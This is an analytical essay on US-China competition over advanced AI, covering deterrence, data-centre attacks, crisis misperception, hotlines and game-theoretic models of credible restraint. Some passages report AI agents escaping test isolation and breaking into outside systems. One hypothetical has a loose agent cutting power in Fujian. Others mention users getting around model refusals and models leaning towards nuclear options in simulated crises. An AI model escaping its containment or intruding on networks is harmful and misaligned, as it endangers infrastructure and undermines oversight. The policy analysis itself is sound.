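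RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that the drones were Shaheds, which cost very little compared with the buildings they hit. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banks and payment services stopped working. Amazon divides each region into zones that back one another up, and two of the three Emirati zones went offline. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the backup failed because the attack damaged several sites at once. Spreading an AI project over several buildings in one region would therefore protect it from a fire or a power cut, but much less from an enemy that can locate and strike several of them at once.

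It is unclear whether the attack affected any important AI system. The American armed forces run an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose any effect on their operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

For MAIM, the location and timing of the attack matter as much as the damage. The Gulf sites were close to Iran, while America's largest data centres are thousands of miles from any hostile power. Iran was already at war, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The attack shows that cheap weapons can disable an expensive data centre, and that an American company's data centres can make the country that hosts them a target in a war. It is much weaker evidence of whether China would bomb a data centre in Tennessee during peacetime.

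### The proposal to rehearse an intervention

In August 2026 a CNAS study by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Most discussions of MAIM are about China attacking a leading American project, but Stokes considered a surprise breakthrough that puts China ahead or close to AGI.

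His options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that physical attacks would be the most dangerous option. The headline oversimplifies his proposal. He wanted agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify an attack, what they would have to hit, and how likely a general war would be.

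William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also warned that some of the report's ideas could enter official policy, noting that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of the think tank, later worked in the White House.

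An exercise is easier to justify than an attack. Officials who have worked through the consequences in advance may be less likely to order a strike in a panic, and the exercise might well convince them that no strike would work. But foreigners who hear about it may mistake it for a plan. The Chinese article presented the proposal as evidence of American hostility rather than as a helpful warning about which activities to avoid. One newspaper's reaction doesn't reveal what Chinese leaders think, but it does show how a deterrent threat can be misunderstood.

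In their case for MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja expect security agencies to prepare for sabotage as part of their ordinary work. Yet Stokes was still urging American agencies to start, and he said that for decades they had not been organised to steal technological secrets. His proposed exercise would also use AGI as the threshold, a term Hendrycks and Khoja consider too vague. If American planners cannot say what level of Chinese AI would justify an attack, Chinese developers have little chance of staying below it.

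### When the target is a company

MAIM assumes that the people who receive the threat can stop the project. In the United States, companies decide what to train and how much of their research to automate. Delaney treats the country as a single decision-maker for simplicity, reasoning that Washington would probably become more involved once China began its attacks. Until then, Beijing might be threatening a government that doesn't know what American companies are doing.

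Suppose China privately told the White House that it would sabotage any American laboratory that fully automated its research. The President could ask the companies to hold back, and he can use export controls to block a release within days, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. But a company can automate its research without releasing anything. Officials would need access to the laboratory to know whether automation had begun. They would also need the legal power to stop it, which the bills before Congress would provide only in part. If one company complied and another did not, China would have to decide whether the United States had broken its word.

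China could also threaten the company directly. In some ways a company should be easier to deter than a state, because it has no territory to defend and its investors care about delays. A government might accept a six-month setback for the sake of world power, while a company could lose its customers to competitors in that time. But this competition also means that sabotaging one company would do less to slow the country, because other laboratories would continue the work. China would have to threaten all of them, and a company that expected its rivals to suffer most might even speed up.

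The lower steps of the ladder work especially badly against a company. Its engineers might mistake covert sabotage for a software fault, or its executives might hide the incident from investors and officials. The government would then miss the warning that was supposed to give it time to negotiate, and the first act of sabotage it noticed might be much more serious.

Washington might not want to restrain a company even if it could. MIRI suggests that governments may let private firms continue because they fear that interference would spoil their own chance of winning. The firms' independence would also give officials an excuse to refuse Chinese demands. An attack would probably change this, since the government could hardly leave a company to defend itself against a foreign state. It might send in soldiers and intelligence officers, or take over the laboratory. Beijing would then be dealing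 with a government that had the authority to halt the project but also a new reason to finish it.

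## Misread signals, accidents and crisis communication

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw what looked like an American missile rising off the coast of Norway. It was a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

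Sabotage and preventive attack are deliberate, but a war could also start by mistake. A race for superintelligence would create more chances for such mistakes, because each government would be looking for signs of something it had never seen before.

### How a crisis could start by mistake

A false report of a breakthrough might be enough to cause a crisis. Suppose a leading American laboratory stops publishing its research, moves its staff into a guarded building and orders a large number of chips. Chinese intelligence might conclude that it was close to superintelligence, although a spy scandal and a large new customer would explain the same facts. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger pointed out that the competition is about expectations of the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears".

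The break-ins of 2026 showed that an escaped AI agent could look like a state attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects such accidents to become normal. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. OpenAI's July test involved an unforeseen interaction of this kind, when a shared software server let supposedly isolated agents work together. Jackson writes mainly about the costs to companies and economies, but two armed forces on alert are also tightly coupled, because each reacts quickly to the other.

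Warning systems can also give false alarms. In November 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. If an AI system merged all the sensor data into a single estimate, officers might have less to check that estimate against. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that some language models, including one from DeepSeek, have leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises, so a model that advised leaders might make a false warning more dangerous.

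Finally, a government may mistake a defensive measure for preparation to attack. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Dispersing missile trucks, sending submarines to sea and isolating command networks protect a nuclear arsenal from a surprise attack, but a state about to launch such an attack would do the same things.

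### An imaginary incident, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can attack software, and a mistake in the setup connects the agent to the internet. The agent then enters the network of a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan. The American navy happens to be holding an exercise nearby.

| Hour | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows | What could stop the escalation |
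|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The company has not noticed that its agent is loose. | Nothing | An alarm at the company that cuts the agent off |
| 3 | There is a blackout in Fujian, probably a local fault. | An intruder using American servers has cut the power to a city and a naval base. | A call from Beijing asking whether an American company has lost control of something |
| 5 | Chinese missile trucks are leaving their garrisons. An AI warning system rates an attack on Taiwan as likely. | Its own forces are dispersing the trucks in case the blackout is the start of an attack. | A message from Beijing explaining the dispersal |
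| 7 | Its own forces are sending submarines to sea and isolating their networks as a precaution. | American forces seem to be making final preparations for a strike. | An agreement to make no further military moves for several hours |
| 9 | Nothing new. The company has found the agent and shut it down, but its lawyers are discussing whom to tell. | The intruder has gone quiet, perhaps because it has finished its work. | A legal duty on the company to tell its government at once |
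| 11 | The company has confessed, and the White House calls Beijing. | The Americans say it was an accident. | Evidence that Chinese engineers can check for themselves |

By the seventh hour, each government has taken reasonable precautions against a threat it could not rule out, and those precautions have become the other side's main evidence. The scenario then assumes a delay of only two hours inside a company, which is optimistic given that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

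The call at the eleventh hour may not be enough, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim it was an accident. To be believed, Washington could hand over the agent's complete logs, including every password it stole and every command it ran. Chinese engineers could check the logs against their own records and use them to fix the security holes. A government that had attacked deliberately would hesitate to share the logs, because it would lose its access to the network. But Washington might hesitate too, especially if the National Security Agency was already spying on the same power company.

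### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an American analyst reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN revealed that the report was wrong and that the analyst had relied on a chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

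The Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes how an analyst at the US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military officials tend to trust, and sent out the report.

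According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four CNN sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the evidence only just before the operation and discovered the error.

The government has not confirmed any of this. A Defense Department official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or operations. Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish what happened. The story therefore depends on anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, although several of them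 agree on the main points.

Much remains unknown, including what the cargo was and whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. TechRadar's headline includes "nuclear arms on board", which goes beyond CNN's account. The mistake came from one analyst's chatbot rather than an automated surveillance system, so better sensors would not have prevented it.

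One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. However, that dispute left time for diplomacy, and armed Americans did not storm the ship. A boarding in 2026 could have led to shooting, though even then both governments would have had strong reasons to stop.

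The case illustrates a danger in using AI to combine intelligence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, then receives a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the ship is carrying them as if it is not. The chance rises to about 9 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to about 50 per cent, but if the second report only rewords the first, the chance should stay at about 9 per cent. When a chatbot merges several sources into one confidently worded paragraph, it is hard to tell whether the reports are independent.

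Tian Feng, a Chinese AI specialist quoted in the Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Experts told CNN that different parts of the American government use different AI tools and have no common standard for verifying the output.

### What war games can show

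Real crises of this kind are rare, so researchers also use war games, in which people play decision-makers. The game closest to the subject of preventive attack is Breakwater, which RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduced in April. Its designers are studying when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they cannot show how likely an attack is.

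RAND has played its "Day After AGI" games much more often. Girven counts 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is roughly 13 players. Players usually act as senior American officials who have to recommend a response to a crisis.

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack, four times. The players most urgently needed to find out who or what was responsible. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

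Attribution was also too slow in the games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven sessions played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda about job losses and AI safety in the United States, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Players struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign interference in time to respond. The officials in the Fujian example would have had the opposite problem of recognising that nobody had ordered what looked like an attack.

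In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players in a RAND game who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. This supports RAND's separate conclusion that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring a decisive and lasting lead, though the support is not fully independent because RAND developed both the game and the theory.

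Small samples limit what any of these games can prove. Even if four groups in a row avoided war, the true chance of war in that game could be as high as about 53 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 52 groups avoided war in the same game, the upper limit would fall to about 6 per cent. That estimate would still apply only to similar players in the same scenario, and a two-hour game cannot reproduce the exhaustion or fear of a real crisis. In the Day After games, the scenario also supplies China's moves, so the results are little guide to how Chinese leaders would behave.

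War on the Rocks argues that a game's value lies in how and why players make their decisions as well as in what they decide, particularly if researchers run it only once or twice. The discussion afterwards is therefore essential to the research. A player might explain that she held back because she did not trust the warning, which would suggest that better evidence could have led her to attack.

Researchers could run many more games if AI played all the parts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on only about half of the 21 possible actions. Today's models are far stronger, but better reasoning would not necessarily make them behave more like frightened officials.

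In a more recent experiment that War on the Rocks describes, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again in a second game, in which the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The crisis escalated only in the third game, after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players' instructions mattered more than the extra weapons. A government that asked an AI adviser how to win a crisis might therefore get much more dangerous advice than one that asked how to end it.

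### Uncertainty or speed

Two contributors to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about the greatest danger in AI development. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it is the speed of the race.

Kreps compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather move through such a period quickly, as long as governments can see roughly what their rivals are doing. For instance, they might publish test results and disclose how much computing power they use without revealing how their models work.

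Kreps also expects AGI to help. It could simulate how the other side would see a blockade or sanctions, and alert leaders to consequences they had missed. If rival governments used similar methods, their forecasts might converge. She acknowledges that models can produce false information and that governments may trust them too much. The Chinese ship example illustrates the risk, because AI created the misunderstanding. Similar forecasts could also be wrong in the same way, leaving both governments confident that a dangerous move was safe.

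Brundage expects companies and countries in a close race to neglect safety and security. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That would leave institutions very little time to adapt, and a state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first.

Suppose a slow path to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 18 per cent. A fast path of three years with the same yearly risk would reduce the total to about 3 per cent, which is Kreps's case for speed. But if racing raised the yearly risk above about 6.5 per cent, the fast path would be more dangerous. Nobody knows the real figures, and Kreps and Brundage would probably disagree most about how much speed raises the yearly risk.

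The bargaining theory of war supports Brundage's view here, because a sudden shift in power gives a rising state less time to compensate a declining one. Openness does not solve this problem and could make it worse, since a government that knows its rival will have superintelligence in six months may have more reason to attack than one that is uncertain.

Progress since the collection appeared has also been much closer to Brundage's forecast than to that of Kreps, who assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AGI arrives soon, governments have little to gain by speeding it up further. Kreps's case for letting rivals see some of what is going on is much stronger, at least for preventing accidents, because it doesn't depend on moving fast.

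### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far relied on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of misunderstanding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but a possible foundation for restraint in other uses of AI. The agreement covers only the decision to launch, so a human leader could still act on a false warning from an AI.

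The next advance after the May 2026 talks in Beijing came in September. The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

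*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, summarises the White House's list of outcomes from the summit. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a communication channel for "SI incidents". Despite the name, both cover AI in general. War on the Rocks quotes a Chinese summary of the summit that uses the term "AI" instead, including in the line "AI must be kept under human control".

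The White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American government broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

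Triolo's threshold would cover a case like the Medicare breach, while Chan's probably would not, since the damage was slight. A low threshold might flood the channel with minor reports, but it would give officials practice and might reveal an intruder before it did any harm. In the Fujian example, Chan's threshold would be met only after the power had gone out.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since officials could otherwise have no information to share. He added that governments would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel's survival in a period of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The Chinese scholar Shen Yi similarly argues in the Global Times article that the two countries can cooperate on emergencies without sharing algorithms or military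 models.

In November Trump and Xi met again, in China. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. The understanding is broader than the 2024 one, because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. It is unclear whether the Dialogue met by its November deadline or whether the incident channel is working. Bessent's account is the only reported result on military AI.

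The word "involved" is also weak, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that commanders under pressure might come to depend on such recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that humans were involved throughout the case of the Chinese ship. The operation stopped because somebody went back to the evidence, so a rule requiring officers to check the original sources before using force might be more useful than one requiring only their presence.

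Specialists in both countries have modest expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, published an argument for small, practical steps instead of a grand bargain. CNAS wants the channels to cover the possible arrival of AGI as well. That would be harder to discuss than accidents, because each side would have to reveal how it might react if the other succeeded.

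### Lessons from the Cold War hotline

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up the original hotline in 1963 as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone line, because leaders could translate written messages carefully and think before replying. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev.

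The best-known early use of the Moscow-Washington hotline came in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. The message prevented the kind of misreading that drives the Fujian example. It was easy to believe because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. They could not have watched an AI agent in the same way, which is why the logs would matter so much.

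War on the Rocks traces how the arrangement grew. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with staff on each side, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. This history suggests that governments could report AI incidents through an established office with trained staff instead of waiting for their presidents to speak. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

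Because these measures are voluntary, a government can easily abandon them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Withdrawal can be a useful warning, but it cuts off the information when other governments most need it.

China's record with hotlines is a more immediate concern. When American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. Chinese officials have sometimes treated talks as a reward for good behaviour, whereas Americans tend to think talks are most valuable when relations are bad. Both sides would need to use a hotline for AI incidents regularly in quiet times, reporting small incidents and testing whether the other replied. Otherwise, Beijing might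 not answer if the first message was about something as serious as a blackout next to a naval base.

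## Promises not to exploit an AI advantage

A hotline can clear up a mistake about a past event, but it is much less useful against the fear that a rival will abuse its power in future, because a government that meant to do so would deny it. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make such a denial believable. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would show other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had systems that made this easy. They call this use of AI "trampling".

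The United States could follow this strategy and still build the strongest AI and grow rich from it. Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit most, because it would lower its own risk of a ruinous war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

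Any such promise faces the commitment problem, and a decisive strategic advantage makes the problem worse in two ways. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that superintelligence has made many times richer. The people in charge may also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint can lose an election, or find near-absolute power more tempting than expected.

### A game between a leader and a rival

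Patell and Guest adapt a model that Fearon published in 1997, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. In their version the leading state tries to show that it is not. The leader may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, in which case it gains V_D. It knows which it is, but the rival does not. The game has three steps:

1. The leader sends a signal of size m, such as a public promise with a penalty attached.
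2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If the rival has waited, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. If it does not, peace continues and neither side loses anything beyond what the signal may have cost.

What the signal achieves depends on when the leader pays for it, and whether good behaviour can reduce the bill. Patell and Guest take four possibilities from the political scientist Kai Quek:

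- Tying hands: the leader pays only if it breaks its promise, for instance through a ruined reputation.
- Sunk costs: the leader pays at once, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is partly a cost of this kind.
- Installment costs: the leader pays in the future, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Reducible costs: the leader pays at once but gets something back if it keeps its promise, as with a deposit.

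An expensive gesture can normally show that a promise is sincere if only a sincere leader would find it worth the money. Sunk costs fail this test because an aggressive leader, whose promise is insincere, has more reason to pay them than a restrained one. Both want to avoid an attack, but the aggressive leader also wants to survive long enough to dominate its rival. If war would mean a loss of 10 and domination a gain of 50, the restrained leader would spend up to 10 to prevent war, and the aggressive leader would spend up to 60. The aggressive leader will therefore match any sum the restrained one is willing to pay, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

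Tying hands can work by removing the leader's incentive to break its promise. An aggressive leader that breaks its promise once it has its advantage gains V_D, the value of domination, but incurs a penalty m. If V_D is 50 and m is 30, it gains 20 overall. The penalty removes the incentive only if m is at least V_D. Aggressive and non-aggressive leaders then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which kind it faces. The same threshold applies to reducible costs.

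In one variant, the rival can tell the two kinds of leader apart by whether they make the promise. Patell and Guest imagine an aggressive state so worried about its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty is also large enough, this state refuses to make the promise. The rival correctly infers that the state is dangerous and attacks, which starts the war that restraint was supposed to prevent.

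Real penalties for broken promises are probably far below V_D. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with a decisive advantage would no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some disincentive would remain, since ruling the world as a tyrant may be less attractive than leading it as an admired and prosperous country. They doubt this would be enough on its own.

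### When intentions might change

Now suppose the leader's character can change, and let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. The rival expects to lose p × V_B by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits only if p is at most c/V_B. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, the threshold is 10 per cent. It waits if p is 8 per cent, because its expected loss from waiting is then only 8, but attacks if p is 12 per cent.

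This result matters when the penalty m is too small to restrain a leader that later becomes aggressive. If m were still at least as large as V_D, even that leader would keep its promise. The calculation also assumes the rival is certain that the leader is restrained today. If the rival were only 95 per cent sure, it could tolerate only about a 5 per cent chance of a later change.

The threshold varies greatly with the kind of attack. The rival might lose 90 in a nuclear war, in which case it would accept up to a 90 per cent chance of domination before starting one. It might lose only 1 from covert sabotage, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. A promise could therefore be enough to prevent a war but not sabotage. Patell and Guest also assume that every attack succeeds. If the rival would lose 10 from an attack that worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 20 per cent.

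A real rival also can't be certain that the leader will ever be able to dominate it. Patell and Guest say the rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to trample others. A simple extension of their model multiplies the probabilities of these three conditions. In the table, c is still 10, V_B is still 100, and each probability assumes that the conditions to its left have been met. The figures are illustrative.

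| Dominance is possible | The leader gets it | The leader would use it | Overall chance | Expected loss from waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 12 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 9 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 24 | Attack |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 8 | Wait |

In the first row, the overall chance of 0.06 is below the threshold of 0.1, so the rival waits even though it thinks the leader is quite likely to abuse its power. In the second row, the rival is more convinced that dominance is possible, but a modest promise that lowers the chance of abuse from 0.4 to 0.3 is enough to keep the peace. By the fourth row, that promise no longer works, even though the leader has not broken it. An impressive new model could cause this change within weeks.

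Someone who accepts Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would put the first figure well below 0.3. The promise also might not have to last for ever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

### What a leader could actually do

The easiest measure is for a developer to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. (Anthropic calls its version a constitution.) The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty, both in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. If the training worked, the model would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty.

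The rule might not work. Users regularly find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the model's files can remove them cheaply. A rival would also have to be confident that there was no secret model without the rule. Even a model that followed the rule could contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider having each model refuse to work on any successor that lacked the rule, but they recognize that the same method could make a bad rule very hard to correct.

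A company could adopt a sovereignty rule on its own, but it might lose its military customers, as Anthropic did when it insisted on its two limits. Chinese planners would probably expect Washington to get a model without the rule, from this company or another.

Limits on internal use are less ambitious. Patell and Guest suggest minimizing access to unrestricted models, auditing any removal of a safeguard, and changing the rules only through a public process. These steps would slow down a determined president and give more people the chance to object, but they would not stop him. A company could apply them to its own staff. But according to RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a state cannot prove that it is holding back if its AI industry is not transparent even to the state itself.

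Limiting the government would require changes in law or military policy. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive weapons projects as Special Access Programs, and it can restrict reports on some of them to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. It could give up that power for weapons derived from AI. Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by machines that was over in an hour would meet neither condition. New rules about AI weapons might persuade rivals that such weapons were about to appear, though Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh that risk.

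A more speculative idea is to place valuable assets with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the two sides could make it as large as they liked. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then to attack. AI chips avoid this problem because the United States could leave them in another country indefinitely and use them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

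But the deposit would have to be worth at least V_D, and superintelligence might make any sum that Congress would approve today look small. Patell and Guest wonder about depositing famous historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. The leader might also take its property back by force, though it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time. A host that depended on American protection might not dare to destroy the chips.

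The last measure is to build weapons that work only in defence. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, called them "active shields" in the 1980s. A full version would fire only after sensing an attack, but its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Limits based on location are simpler. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace, though the example is awkward because such a missile could not retaliate either.

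Missile interceptors seem a better fit, but they could still support an attack. If the United States struck first with other weapons, interceptors that fired only at incoming missiles would protect it from retaliation. A rival would therefore need to know what other weapons the United States had, as well as how the interceptors worked.

| Measure | Could a company adopt it alone? | Who might believe it |
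|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in a model's rules | Yes, for the models it controls | Customers and friendly governments that can test the model |
| Limits on internal use | Yes, for its own staff but not for government agencies | Anyone who trusts the auditors |
| Chips held in another country | In part, since it could move the chips but could not pledge them on the government's behalf | A rival that trusts the host to act |
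| Weapons that work only in defence | No | A rival that can inspect the weapons and account for the rest of the arsenal |

Patell and Guest also discuss penalties that would take effect automatically, such as cutting the power to military data centres after an American first strike. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return by default if a party reported a serious breach. When Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. An automatic penalty still depends on other governments to carry it out, unless a machine does so. If a machine does, a false alarm could be disastrous. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and they are not sure it should.

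### Promises backed by resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also promise to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested a plan to subjugate others. The two promises depend on each other, since China would have little reason to give up sabotage if it still expected the United States to dominate it later.

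Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He also proposes better intelligence about the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, from dispersed data centres to a public that can cope with disruption. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium". In terms of the game, staying roughly even makes dominance less likely, and resilience reduces what a successful attack could achieve. But American investment meant to avoid falling behind may look to Beijing like an attempt to pull further ahead.

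Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that its advantages will take years to have their full effect. Progress in 2026 has certainly been uneven. He also predicted in February that the first serious AI incidents might be only months away, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The slow pace he assumes is much less certain. He concedes that crossing a single, profound threshold could make leaders fear strategic defeat, and his plan would then be under much greater strain.

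The "rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller requires even less trust. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. On RAND's podcast they compared the race to taking a boat down unmapped rapids, where staying upright matters more than speed. Their historical model is the change between the 1950s, when the superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when both had arsenals that could survive one. Frelinger said a president could then choose to put off starting a nuclear war.

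That change calmed both superpowers because both became harder to disarm. If only the United States became resilient, it would have less to fear from Chinese sabotage, but China would be no safer from American domination. To feel reassured, China would have to become resilient too, so Washington would have to tolerate Chinese defences that it might prefer to defeat.

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also argue for "restraint", but they use the word in an older sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to trade and investment. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence protects the American homeland. An AI gap between the two countries would matter to them only if it grew large enough to undermine that protection.

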